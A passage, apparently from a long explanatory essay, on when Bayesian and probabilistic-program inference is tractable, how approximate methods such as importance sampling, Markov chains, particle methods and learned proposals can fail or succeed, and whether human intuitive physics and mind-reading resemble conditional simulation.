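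The program with 11 diseases and 7 symptoms has treewidth 11, because every symptom shares a table with all the diseases. QMR-DT, the real diagnostic model, has about 600 diseases and 4,000 symptoms. Gao (2012), in *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference*, calculated when two-layer networks like this become difficult. If each symptom has three possible causes picked at random, the treewidth almost certainly stays at 4 or below with fewer than one symptom per six diseases. Above 0.63 symptoms per disease, the treewidth almost certainly grows in proportion to the number of diseases, and QMR-DT has nearly seven symptoms per disease.

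Such a random network is still sparse, with only three arrows into each symptom. So inference isn't necessarily easy in a model where everything has few direct causes. But real networks aren't random, and Gao concluded that random ones are a poor test for algorithms that depend on treewidth.

### Does anything else about the graph help?

Chandrasekaran and colleagues asked whether some other property of a graph, besides low treewidth, could guarantee fast inference. They proved that, under two assumptions, no such property exists. In any family of graphs whose treewidth keeps growing, there are models with yes-or-no variables for which inference takes more than polynomial time in the treewidth.

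The proof shows that a graph of high enough treewidth can represent a model on which inference is hard. Inference is hard on some planar graphs, which are graphs that can be drawn on a flat surface without crossing edges. We can produce any planar graph by deleting and merging parts of a large enough grid, and we can produce that grid in the same way from a graph of high enough treewidth. We can simulate these deletions and merges by choosing the numbers in the model's tables. To delete an edge, we fill its table with 1s, so that the two variables no longer influence each other directly. To merge two variables, we use a table that forces them to be equal.

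One assumption, since proved by Chandra Chekuri and Julia Chuzhoy, was that the treewidth needed to guarantee that a graph contains a grid grows only polynomially with the grid's size. The other is a slightly stronger version of P ≠ NP, which states that NP problems remain hard even for programs given helpful text of polynomial length, prepared in advance for each input size. The proof needs the stronger version because finding the grid inside a given graph may be hard, but the prepared text can include the grid's location.

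Chandrasekaran and colleagues also gave sharper bounds that assumed the exponential-time hypothesis, but these lost their support when the hypothesis turned out to be false. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) shows how to count the solutions of a 3-SAT formula in time 2 to a power that grows more slowly than n, so the posterior in the reduction with the extra coin is also easier to compute than many researchers had assumed.

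In practice, nothing changes. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's similar algorithm begins to do better than exhaustive search only when the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. According to Computational Complexity, the algorithm also gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The same obstacle probably applies to Bayesian networks in general.

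### When the numbers help

The treewidth theorem allows any numbers in the tables, but the numbers in a real model may have a pattern that makes inference faster. In 1989, David Heckerman exploited one such pattern, the noisy-OR rule in the disease model.

Under this rule, a symptom is absent only if every possible cause fails to produce it. Since the diseases are independent beforehand, the probability that a patient has none of a given set of symptoms is a product with one factor for each disease. We can get the probability of symptoms that are present from such products, because

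P(fever and sore neck) = 1 − P(no fever) − P(no sore neck) + P(neither).

With 600 diseases, this takes about 1,800 multiplications instead of a sum over 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations. Symptoms known to be absent add almost no work, but each symptom known to be present doubles the number of products. The calculation is fast for a typical patient. A patient with 20 symptoms requires about a million products, which is manageable, but one with 40 requires about a trillion, which makes the calculation slow.

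### Few variables with many values

A small treewidth also does not guarantee fast inference if the variables have many possible values. Bodlaender and colleagues show this with a problem about groups of friends. Suppose a program picks five people independently from a social network of 1,000 members, and we observe that all five are friends with one another. The model has only five variables for the people, ten for whether each pair are friends, and one for whether all ten pairs are friends. But just deciding whether the observation is possible means determining whether the network contains five mutual friends.

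Trying every choice takes 1,000⁵ steps, and for groups of k people the exponent is k. Parameterized complexity theory studies when this growth in the exponent can be avoided, measuring running time separately in the input size and in a parameter, here the number of variables. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if it has an algorithm whose running time may grow drastically with the parameter, but whose exponent on the input size does not. Inference is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter combines treewidth and the number of values per variable. When the parameter is the number of variables alone, Bodlaender and colleagues prove that determining whether a probability is positive is complete for a class called W[1]. Researchers generally believe that the hardest problems in W[1] are not fixed-parameter tractable. The exponential-time hypothesis would have implied this, and its failure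 removes that argument but does not provide a fast algorithm for finding groups of friends.

To draw one sample from a Bayesian network, a program needs to remember a variable's value only until it has drawn all the variables that depend directly on it. If it never has to remember more than 40 yes-or-no values at once, 40 bits of working memory are enough. The usual exact methods need a table with a row for every combination of those values, which is about a trillion rows. Bodlaender and colleagues show that, if a conjecture from 2018 is true, deterministic exact methods can't avoid this kind of growth in memory without taking far longer.

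### Circuits built for inference

A designer can avoid slow inference by allowing only models for which inference is always fast. Probabilistic circuits follow this approach. They developed from Adnan Darwiche's arithmetic circuits and from the sum-product networks that Hoifung Poon and Pedro Domingos introduced in 2011.

A probabilistic circuit calculates probabilities with weighted sums and products. For the original lawn model, one circuit is

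0.2 × R × W × (0.1 × S + 0.9 × S′) + 0.8 × R′ × (0.1 × S × W + 0.9 × S′ × W′).

R stands for rain, S for the sprinkler and W for a wet lawn, and R′, S′ and W′ stand for their opposites. To answer a question, we set each letter to 0 if the observation rules it out and to 1 otherwise. For a wet lawn, only W′ is 0, and the circuit gives a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. For rain and a wet lawn, R′ is also 0, and the circuit gives 0.2. Dividing 0.2 by 0.28 gives the posterior probability of rain, about 0.71.

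This works because the parts of each product in the circuit must involve different variables, and the parts of each sum must involve the same variables. Setting both letters for an unobserved variable to 1 then adds up all its possibilities correctly in a single pass. Answering any question of this kind with a circuit of a million operations takes two passes, which run in milliseconds.

The hard step is then building the circuit. A program can convert a Bayesian network of low treewidth into a small circuit, and sometimes a network of high treewidth too, if its tables contain many zeros or repeated values. No program can do so quickly for every network unless P = PP, because a circuit for the coin-flipping model would give the number of solutions of F. Researchers therefore often learn a circuit directly from data, which lets them limit its size, but the circuit may only approximate the true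 distribution. Some problems can remain hard even with a small circuit, such as finding the most probable combination of values.

### What the permanent shows about circuits

Probabilistic circuits use only additions and multiplications, and the junction-tree method uses these plus some divisions. The theorem VP ≠ VNP, proved in November 2026, bears on whether a cleverer arrangement of the same operations would work for every model.

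Suppose a radar screen shows n blips, one from each of n aircraft. For every blip i and aircraft j, a weight aᵢⱼ measures how well they match. The weight of a complete assignment of blips to aircraft is the product of the weights of its pairs. To turn these products into probabilities, we divide each by their sum over all assignments. This sum is called a partition function, as is the 0.28 we divided by in the lawn example.

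For the radar model, the partition function is the permanent of the matrix of weights. With two aircraft it is

a₁₁a₂₂ + a₁₂a₂₁.

With 20 aircraft, the permanent has more than two billion billion terms. The determinant of a matrix has the same terms, but half have a minus sign, which makes the determinant easy to compute. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the best known circuits for the permanent of an n × n matrix have a size of about 2ⁿ.

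VP is roughly the class of polynomials that polynomial-size circuits can compute using additions and multiplications, and VNP contains exponentially long sums of such polynomials. The determinant is in VP, while the permanent is in VNP and is as hard as any polynomial in it. According to Computational Complexity, Anthropic's proof shows that any circuit for the permanent must have size at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant c, which eventually exceeds every polynomial.

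Neither Aaronson nor Computational Complexity discusses probabilistic inference, but the theorem seems to have a direct consequence for it. The radar model is an ordinary graphical model, with one variable for each blip and a table for each pair of blips that forbids them from sharing an aircraft. If, for every kind of graphical model, a circuit of polynomial size could calculate the partition function from the numbers in the tables, then such a circuit could calculate the permanent, which the theorem rules out. This conclusion doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproved assumption.

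Probabilistic circuits normally use only positive weights, and Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir proved in 1982 that circuits without subtraction need exponential size to compute the permanent, so the result was already largely known for probabilistic circuits. The new theorem also rules out small circuits that use subtraction, the operation that makes the determinant easy to compute.

The new bound is also far weaker than exponential. With c = 1 and a base-2 logarithm, it would exceed n³ only if there were more than 134 million aircraft. For ordinary programs, which aren't restricted to arithmetic, the intractability of inference still depends on P ≠ PP, or on P ≠ NP for rough answers. Aaronson lowered an estimate of the probability that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% when the exponential-time hypothesis failed, and raised it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP.

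The permanent is also an example of a quantity that is hard to compute exactly but easy to approximate. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that computing it is #P-complete even if every entry is 0 or 1. In 2001 Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a randomised algorithm that, for any matrix without negative entries, gets within 1% of the permanent with high probability in polynomial time. The running time grows polynomially in the inverse of the allowed error.

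Roughly counting the solutions of a logical formula is hard because a rough count would show whether the formula has any. That argument doesn't apply to the radar model, because a fast algorithm can determine whether any complete assignment has positive weight. If the matrix can have negative entries, large terms in the permanent can cancel, and even determining whether the permanent is positive becomes #P-hard. Inference avoids this problem because probabilities are never negative.

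## Approximate inference and what it guarantees

The fast algorithm for approximating the permanent is proven to get close enough in a known time. Most models have no such algorithm, so people use general-purpose methods. Freer and colleagues point to one such family, Markov chain Monte Carlo, as a practical way to implement QUERY. These methods avoid simulating and rejecting huge numbers of runs, but each can fail, sometimes without visible signs.

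### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws runs from a distribution we choose, called the proposal, and weights them to correct for that choice. A run that fits the observation gets a weight equal to its probability under the model divided by its probability under the proposal. Other runs get weight zero. The estimated probability of rain is the total weight of the runs with rain divided by the total weight of all runs.

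Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that a good estimate takes about exp(D) samples, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the proposal:

D = sum over all runs x of posterior(x) × log(posterior(x) / proposal(x)).

The logarithm is natural, and D is zero if the two distributions are the same. If the proposal is the prior, conditioning on C multiplies the probability of every accepted run by 1/P(C). The ratio inside the logarithm is then always 1/P(C), so D = log(1/P(C)) and exp(D) = 1/P(C), which is the expected number of tries QUERY needs.

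A better proposal can greatly reduce this number. In the first example below, QUERY searches for a number from 1 to 180 that is divisible by 2, 3 and 5. In the second, 50 independent yes-or-no details must all match an observation, and the probability that they do is 2⁻⁵⁰ under the prior.

| Condition | Proposal | exp(D) |
|---|---|---|
| divisible by 2, 3 and 5 | any number from 1 to 180 (the prior) | 30 |
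| divisible by 2, 3 and 5 | multiples of 10 only | 3 |
| 50 details match | each matches with probability 0.5 (the prior) | about 10¹⁵ |
| 50 details match | each matches with probability 0.8 | about 70,000 |
| 50 details match | each matches with probability 0.9 | 194 |

These figures are thresholds, and a reliable estimate takes several times as many samples. For example, with the prior as proposal, 30 draws have a 36% chance of producing no acceptable number. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for estimating the probability of a rare event: the number of samples must be large compared with the ratio posterior(x) / proposal(x) for typical runs x from the posterior.

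The difference between the two rules matters when this ratio varies a lot. Suppose a proposal for the lawn example generates only wet lawns but includes rain in just one run in 1,000. Rain has a posterior probability of 0.71, so the ratio for runs with rain is about 714, while exp(D) is only about 76. We would need thousands of samples. With 100, there is a 90% chance that none includes rain, and we would then estimate its probability as zero.

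Those 100 samples would all have the same weight, so nothing in them would look wrong. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against using the sample variance to judge whether an estimate has converged, and here that variance would be zero. The true variance can be misleadingly large. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) describes a case in which it is infinite even though D, and so the required number of samples, is finite.

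### Markov chains

Markov chain Monte Carlo starts with one run that fits the observation and repeatedly changes it. In the Metropolis version, the program proposes a small random change and accepts it if the new run is at least as probable as the old one. Otherwise, it accepts the change with probability equal to the new run's probability divided by the old one's. Because the rule uses only this ratio, the program never has to calculate P(C). If the chain can reach every possible run, the proportion of time it spends on each one converges to that run's posterior probability.

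Convergence can take a very long time if the solutions form separate groups. *Identification-aware Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Kitagawa and Kuang, 2025) gives an example with two yes-or-no unknowns, which we can picture as the switches at either end of a hallway. The lamp is on, so the switches are almost certainly in the same position. The posterior probability is 0.49999 for both up, 0.49999 for both down, and 0.00001 for each mixed position.

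They use Gibbs sampling, which redraws one unknown at a time given the current values of the others. From "both down", the chain can reach "both up" only through a mixed position, and each redraw has a one in 50,000 chance of moving to a mixed position. In their simulation, the chain never left "both down" over 10,000 iterations. Over a million, it spent 52.2% of its time at "both down" and 47.8% at "both up".

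*Slow mixing of Gibbs sampling for the quantum Curie-Weiss model* (2026) reviews a simple bound that explains such delays. If a chain starts at random within a group of solutions, the probability that it is outside the group after t steps is at most t times the probability of leaving in one step. For the switches, this probability is at most 20% after 10,000 redraws. Wider gaps between groups cause much longer delays. *Decomposition Bounds for MCMC with Mixture Targets* (Qin, 2026) proves bounds on the time needed that grow only polynomially with the number of groups but exponentially with the distance between neighbouring groups.

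Kitagawa and Kuang remedy this by adding occasional jumps between solutions that explain the observation equally well. The jumps remove the delay without changing the posterior, but the programmer has to know which solutions are equivalent. Starting several chains in different places can reveal the problem if at least one starts in the other group.

### Particles that copy each other

Sequential Monte Carlo runs many simulations, called particles, at once and introduces the evidence gradually. In the earlier model of rain on successive nights, 60 wet mornings in a row have a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, so QUERY would need about 25 trillion tries. With sequential Monte Carlo, we can instead simulate one night for each of 1,000 particles, drop those with a dry lawn, and copy randomly chosen survivors until there are 1,000 again. Around 60% survive on a typical morning. Repeating this for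 all 60 mornings takes 60,000 simulated nights.

Because of the copying, only about 20 of the original 1,000 particles will have any descendants left by the last morning. The sample is good for estimating last night's weather, but any estimate of the first night's weather is based on only those 20 particles.

The method also works when evidence does not arrive in stages, because we can create the stages ourselves. *Polynomial complexity sampling from multimodal distributions using sequential Monte Carlo* (Han, Iyer and Slepčev, 2025) analyses a version that starts with a flattened distribution, in which particles cross easily between groups, and sharpens it step by step. At each stage, the particles move at random for a while. The program then weights each particle by how much more probable it is under the next, sharper distribution, and copies the particles in proportion to their weights.

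The theorem concerns a smooth distribution with two separate peaks. A single chain takes time exponential in the sharpness of the peaks, while the particles take only polynomial time. The programmer doesn't have to know where the peaks are, but each peak must hold a substantial share of the probability. A narrow peak that hardly shows in the flattened distribution may receive no particles, and later copying cannot put any there. Han and colleagues note that, in general, the variance of the error typically grows exponentially with the number of stages.

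### Fitting an answer

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The programmer chooses a family of simple distributions, and the computer searches for the member closest to the posterior. A simpler method is to find the single most probable run and return it every time. *Variational Program Inference* (2010) shows the weakness of this method with three dice that add up to 7. There are 15 equally probable combinations, and the method returns only one of them.

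A fitted distribution can do better, but "closest" usually means the smallest divergence of the fit from the posterior, which is the reverse of the D that determines how many samples importance sampling needs. Suppose we fit the hallway switches with a distribution that treats them as independent. If each switch were up half the time, the fit would give a probability of 1/2 to mixed positions, which are almost impossible, and the reverse divergence penalises this heavily. The best fit therefore puts nearly all its probability on one solution, say "both down", and almost none on "both up". More computation will not correct this, because no distribution in the family matches the posterior.

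This fit would also be a terrible proposal for importance sampling, since it would generate "both up" only about once in 2.5 billion draws. Minimising D itself over independent distributions gives one in which each switch is up half the time. This distribution describes the posterior poorly but is an excellent proposal, with exp(D) equal to 2.

Amortised inference minimises D in this second direction. We run the model many times to produce pairs of hidden causes and observations, then train a neural network to predict the causes from the observation. The standard training objective is to give the true causes a high probability. Averaged over simulated observations, this is the same as minimising the divergence of the posterior from the network's output. Training is slow, but the network then produces a guess for each new observation almost immediately.

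The average is over the observations that the model typically produces. In the model of diseases, about 3.5% of simulated patients have both a fever and a sore neck, so a million simulations provide about 35,000 examples. A combination of symptoms with probability 2⁻⁵⁰ would almost certainly not appear among them, and there is no guarantee that the network's guess for it will be good. If the guess is used as a proposal for importance sampling, the result converges to the correct answer as the number of samples grows, as long as the network never assigns zero probability to a possible cause.

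| Method | With unlimited computation | After a limited time |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection (QUERY) | exact samples | any sample already produced is exact |
| Importance sampling | correct if the proposal covers the posterior | depends on D, which is usually unknown |
| Markov chain | correct if the chain can reach every solution | no general guarantee |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | correct as the number of particles grows | bounds for some kinds of model |
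| Variational fitting | the best fit in the family at most | no general guarantee |
| Amortised network | no guarantee by itself | no guarantee by itself |
| Guaranteed bounds | narrow to the true value for many programs | the true value is always inside |

### Guaranteed bounds

The last row of the table describes methods that calculate an interval containing the true posterior probability. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (Zaiser, Murawski and Ong, 2024) presents two of them for programs with whole-number variables and illustrates both with a puzzle by Elchanan Mossel. Someone rolls a die until a 6 appears, and the puzzle is to find the average number of rolls, given that all of them were even.

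Most people answer 3, as if the die had only the faces 2, 4 and 6. In a survey on a mathematics blog, only 27% of participants chose the correct answer, 1.5. Long sequences are likely to include an odd number, so conditioning on every roll being even favours short sequences.

The first method follows the loop for a fixed number of rounds and tracks the probability that it is still running. Each roll ends the sequence with probability 1/6, violates the observation with probability 1/2, and continues with probability 1/3, so the sequence is still going after two rolls with probability 1/9. We can bound the posterior by assuming that the unresolved runs end in the most and least favourable ways. After ten rolls, one run in 59,049 is unresolved, and the posterior probability that a single roll was enough must lie between 0.66663 and 0.66675. The exact value is 2/3. Like the earlier bounds on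 a sampler's output, the interval shrinks to the true value for any program that stops with probability one.

This method cannot give an upper bound on the average number of rolls, because the unresolved runs might be extremely long. The second method is to find an envelope, a set of values that are at least as large as the starting probabilities and shrink by a fixed factor in every round. In the puzzle, we can give n completed rolls the value 1/2ⁿ. One more round moves a third of each value to the next number of rolls, where it is 2/3 of the envelope's value. The next round leaves at most 4/9, and so on. Adding up all the rounds gives at most three times the envelope, so the probability of still rolling after n rolls is at most 3/2ⁿ, which falls fast enough to bound the average.

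Their program, Diabolo, searches for such envelopes automatically. It found one for 37 of 43 test programs, in at most three seconds each. Five of the others have no suitable envelope, and the search for the sixth ran out of time. For the puzzle, Diabolo puts the average between 1.499 and 1.501. Other bounds are much looser. For a random walk in three dimensions, it puts the average between 9.4 and 685,000. The methods do not handle continuous distributions, and the second does not scale to very large programs.

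Bounds can also expose errors in other methods. Zaiser and colleagues describe an earlier case in which the popular tool Pyro gave wrong results for a program with a loop. Its Markov chain method apparently assumed that every run makes the same number of random choices. The output looked like an ordinary posterior but lay outside the guaranteed bounds.

The more recent *Generating Functions Meet Occupation Measures* (Haase, Batz and colleagues, 2026) aims for exact answers. It calculates the average number of times a loop visits each state. A run can reach a final state at most once, so for final states this average is the probability of ending there. The accompanying program solved 10 of 12 test cases, three of them with a template supplied by the user. The paper also shows that some valid bounds have no envelope of the kind Diabolo uses. The method does not yet handle conditioning.

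*Type-Directed Discretization of Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (Wu, Jacobs et al., 2026) extends exact inference to some programs with continuous values. If a program only checks whether soil moisture is below 0.2 or below 0.5, the paper's system, SLICE, replaces the moisture value with three intervals. If moisture is uniform between 0 and 1, the intervals have probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Given that the moisture is below 0.5, the probability that it is below 0.2 is then 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. SLICE cannot do this if the program compares two random real numbers. It also excludes observations of probability zero, where the noncomputability theorem applies.

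### Why inference often works anyway

People use these methods successfully every day, although even approximate inference is NP-hard. That result concerns the worst case, so a method can fail on models built from arbitrary logical formulas and still work well on models with a helpful structure.

Chatterjee and Diaconis give the example of paths that cross a square grid from one corner to the opposite one, moving only up or right. A 100-by-100 grid has about 9 × 10⁵⁸ such paths. To sample them uniformly, we can use a proposal that flips a coin at every step until the path hits an edge of the grid, after which the remaining steps are forced. This proposal is close enough to uniform that exp(D) is only about 4. The number of samples importance sampling needs depends on how well the proposal matches the target, and the number of possibilities affects it only by changing that match.

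Repetition is another kind of structure. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Inference in Recursive Probabilistic Programs* (2012) points out that different runs of a recursive program often repeat the same smaller calculations. An inference algorithm can do each calculation once and reuse the result, whereas rejection sampling might need exponentially many tries.

Prior knowledge can also help by ruling out most of the wrong explanations, which leaves the chain with fewer places to get stuck. Kitagawa and Kuang tested their jumps on an economic model with 153 parameters. With a vague prior, the jumps reduced the error in one comparison with a reference calculation by about 74%. With an informative prior, the ordinary chain gave similar results without the jumps.

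Learned proposals can use structure that nobody has written down. A network that gets each of 50 details right 90% of the time reduces the number of samples needed from 10¹⁵ to a few hundred or thousand. It can learn to do this only if the observation contains usable clues, which everyday observations usually do, unlike the output of a secure cipher.

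## Does human common sense work this way?

Learned guesses and helpful structure can make inference fast, so people could in principle reason by conditional simulation. To test whether they do, psychologists have compared people's judgements with the output of simulation programs. They usually report a correlation, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

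### Block towers

In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) showed 13 people 60 towers of ten blocks and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 whether each would fall. They compared the average ratings with the predictions of a program built on a physics engine, the kind of software that moves objects in video games. In each run, the program shifts the blocks at random, typically by a fifth of a block's shorter side, and adds a random push about as strong as a light tap. Its prediction is the proportion of blocks that fall, averaged over many runs.

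The program's ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with people's ratings, but only 0.64 without the random shifts and pushes. One tower stands up, but almost any small shift would topple it. Both people and the noisy program rated it among the least stable. People were right about 66% of the time, so the program matched many of their mistakes as well as their successes.

Battaglia and colleagues then used the same program for four other tasks, each time comparing it with a version that left something out:

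| Question | Full program | Reduced program | What the reduced program leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the tower fall? | 0.92 | 0.64 | random shifts and pushes |
| Which way will it fall? | 0.80 | 0.61 | random shifts and pushes |
| Will it fall, if some blocks are heavier? | 0.80 | 0.63 | differences in weight |
| Which way, if some blocks are heavier? | 0.78 | 0.41 | differences in weight |
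| Which colour of block will fall off a bumped table? | 0.89 | 0.68 | obstacles on the table |

These experiments test only the forward-simulation part of the proposal. The program runs from a scene to its outcome, like QUERY's prior program, and never rejects a run. The conditioning comes earlier, when a person works out from an image where the blocks are, and Battaglia and colleagues replaced that step with random shifts around the true positions. Forward prediction is the easy part because a few runs give a rough probability however many blocks there are. The researchers estimated from the variation in people's answers that each judgement used about three to seven simulations.

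Random shifts may also be too simple a model of what people see and remember. Uddenberg, Kwak and Scholl (2026), in *Reconstructing mental representations of block towers*, report that visual working memory is biased towards physical stability. If people remember a tower as steadier than it was, a simulation that starts from that memory will have a systematic error that averaging over more runs will not remove.

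The main rival theory is that people apply learned rules. *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability* gives the example of someone who has seen a half-supported cup fall off a table and expects a half-supported plate to fall too. Battaglia and colleagues tested combinations of geometric features, such as the height of the tower, and found that these combinations predicted people's judgements less well than simulation did in all five experiments. This counts against the features they tried, but other rules might do better.

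Brain imaging offers a different kind of evidence. If certain regions simulate what will happen next, they should be more active when a scene is unstable, because there is more to simulate. *Invariant representation of physical stability in the human brain* reports this pattern in regions associated with physical reasoning. But a brain that used a rule to recognise instability might also respond more strongly to unstable scenes.

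### Working out what someone wants

Conditioning plays a larger part in judgements about other people. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) used animations of a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) share two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot but walks past it and around a building. The student finds the Lebanese truck in the far spot and goes back to the Korean one.

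Most people conclude that the student wanted Mexican food and expected to find it behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears. A simplified version of QUERY reaches the same conclusion. Of the six possible orders of preference, walking past the Korean truck rules out the two that put Korean first. Turning back from the Lebanese truck rules out those that put Lebanese above Korean. The only order left is Mexican, then Korean, then Lebanese. The full model is less strict because its simulated student usually takes the best action but sometimes a worse one.

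Sixteen participants rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. Baker and colleagues compared their model with two reduced versions and with a rule based on movement, which used ten weights fitted to the participants' ratings:

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| the student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| walking costs the student nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
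| rule based on movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The movement rule was about as good as the full model for beliefs but much worse for desires. In a second experiment, participants could not see the food carts and inferred their positions from how someone searched for them. The full model reached 0.91 and the movement rule 0.61, even though the rule now had 48 fitted weights. This is good evidence that people use some model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions.

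The 0.91 for desires is less impressive than it looks, because the 73 scenarios fall into seven types, such as "goes straight to the near truck", and the result depends mostly on differences between those types. Within a type, people's ratings of desires hardly varied, and the model's predictions had almost no relation to them.

### Table tennis

*Ping Pong in Church* (Gerstenberg and Goodman, 2012) tested the table tennis program described earlier, in which players have fixed strengths but are lazy in 10% of matches. Thirty people saw the results of 20 small tournaments, some for single players and some for pairs, and rated one player's strength after each. The correlation between the program's estimates and the average ratings was 0.98. The median correlation for individual participants was 0.92, so the close fit did not come only from averaging.

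In a second experiment, 20 people rated a player, then learned from a commentator that somebody had been lazy in a particular match, and rated the player again. The correlation was 0.97. The program needed no changes to handle the new kind of evidence.

A win is weaker evidence of strength if the loser was lazy. In the program, an average player has strength 10 and a strong one might have 13. Suppose that Ann, who is trying hard, beats Ben. If Ben was trying too, a strong Ann wins with probability 0.84 and an average Ann with probability 0.5, so the win multiplies the odds that she is strong by about 1.7. If Ben was lazy and played at half strength, even an average Ann wins almost every time, so the win barely changes those odds.

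One prediction failed. The program rates Ann slightly higher if she beats Ben once and Ben then beats two other people than if she beats Ben repeatedly, but the participants rated her about the same in both cases. Gerstenberg and Goodman point out that the program would match these ratings if its players were lazy more often.

The instructions told participants that strengths were fixed and that players underperformed 10% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that people can reason well with a model someone has described to them, but not how they would get such a model on their own.

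### Did researchers choose tasks and models that fit?

Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, argue that the evidence for theories of this kind is much weaker than people believe. They object that researchers choose tasks on which people do well, and choose the details of each model after seeing the data. A Bayesian model needs a prior, a set of hypotheses and a rule for turning the posterior into an answer. A researcher with enough freedom in choosing these can make a model fit many different patterns of judgement.

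The *Supplement to “How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?”* re-examines three published models. It applies one of them, unchanged, to balance beams, a task closely related to the original. It keeps the structure of the other two, which concern communication and the lengths of poems, but changes choices such as the data behind the prior. If a reasonable change ruins the fit, the original fit is weak evidence for the theory.

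The experiments above give them some support. Baker and colleagues created 78 scenarios but left out five in which the student's behaviour did not fit the assumption of rationality. Adjusting the rate of laziness to fix the table tennis program would be another example, although Gerstenberg and Goodman reported the program's failure.

*Relevant and Robust* (Goodman, Frank and colleagues, 2015), whose co-authors included Battaglia and Hamrick, defended the models. The block tower experiments also partly answer the charge of adjusting models. Battaglia and colleagues chose the size of the random shifts to fit the first task and kept it for the other four. They changed the size of the pushes only for the bumped table. A model that fitted the first task by luck would probably have done badly on the rest.

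The criticism of the choice of tasks is harder to answer, because all five involve rigid objects that move for a short time. Marcus and Davis wrote that the reply did nothing to ease their concerns.

### Where simulation struggles

In 2016 Davis and Marcus argued that simulation suits only some physical reasoning. It works best for prediction when the reasoner has nearly complete information and a good theory, and when the events happen on similar scales of size and time. Much everyday reasoning is different. For example, a person who puts a sealed bottle of water in a bag and walks to work knows that the water will still be in the bottle when they arrive. To predict this, a physics engine would need the shapes of the bottle and the bag, the movement of the water, and every step of the walk.

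Filling in the missing details at random, as QUERY does, takes a lot of work to reach a conclusion that seems obvious. Even 1,000 simulated walks without a leak would not rule out a leak probability of about 0.3%, because at that rate there is still a 5% chance of seeing no leaks. Battaglia and colleagues accept that people may use other methods when simulation would take too much time and precision.

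This objection is serious for a physics engine in the head, but less so for conditional simulation in general. A probabilistic program can work at any level of detail. It could use a single rule that the contents of a closed container move with the container, and never represent the water's surface. But somebody, or some process in the brain, has to choose the right level of detail for each question, and the experiments described here do not explain how.

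Another problem is that people's judgements can break the rules of probability. In 2020 Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues showed people physical scenes and asked how likely it was that one event would happen, or that the same event and another would both happen. On average, people rated the pair as more likely than the single event, though two events together can never be more likely than one of them alone. Psychologists already knew this error, called the conjunction fallacy, from verbal problems.

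A person who estimates probabilities by counting simulations cannot make this error if the same runs answer both questions, because every run that contains both events contains each of them. With separate runs, the error can occur by chance. If the single event has probability 0.5, the pair has probability 0.4, and a person runs five simulations for each question, the pair will occur in more runs than the single event about 26% of the time. But over many people, the average estimates would still be 0.5 and 0.4, so chance does not explain a consistent reversal.

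An additional assumption might explain the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a pair of events more probable than one of them alone. Suppose people correct for small samples with the formula (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of simulations, out of n, in which the event happens. This pulls estimates towards 1/2, more strongly when n is small. If the single event has probability 0.2 and people run ten simulations, their average estimate is 3/12 = 0.25. If the pair has probability 0.15 but is harder to imagine, so that they run only two, their average estimate is 1.3/4 = 0.325. This reproduces the fallacy, but unless an independent test supports the assumption, it is the kind of added detail that Marcus and Davis complain about.

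### Why noncomputability matters less here

We learn less about the mind from noncomputability than from the other limit on computing probabilities. For a computable model, conditioning is always computable if the observation has positive probability, and no one perceives a quantity to infinitely many digits. In the tower model, people misjudge the position of a block by about a fifth of its width. They also do not need exact answers. For a rating from 1 to 7, a whole number is enough.

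The theorem limits the strong version of the language of thought hypothesis, which holds that people can represent every computable probabilistic model. If they can, they must be able to represent some models in which they cannot condition correctly. This is not very damaging to the hypothesis, since people can understand a description of a sprinkler that turns on when a program finishes without being able to predict whether the program will ever finish.

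Intractability is harder to avoid because it affects models with a few dozen ordinary yes-or-no causes, and it affects rough answers as well as exact ones.

### The tractability argument

Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, use this to argue against unrestricted Bayesian theories of the mind. Their argument, from 2011, has three premises and a conclusion:

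1. People can carry out only those computations that take a realistic amount of time.
2. Exact Bayesian inference in arbitrary models takes too long.
3. Approximate Bayesian inference in arbitrary models also takes too long.
4. Therefore, people do not carry out exact or approximate Bayesian inference in arbitrary models.

Few people would deny the first premise as stated, but it's less clear that complexity theorists draw the boundary of "realistic" in the right place. An exponential method is fine for a small problem, and the food cart experiment had only 24 possible arrangements. Still, a theory of common sense has to cover everyday situations such as kitchens and conversations, and even 40 yes-or-no unknowns have over a trillion combinations.

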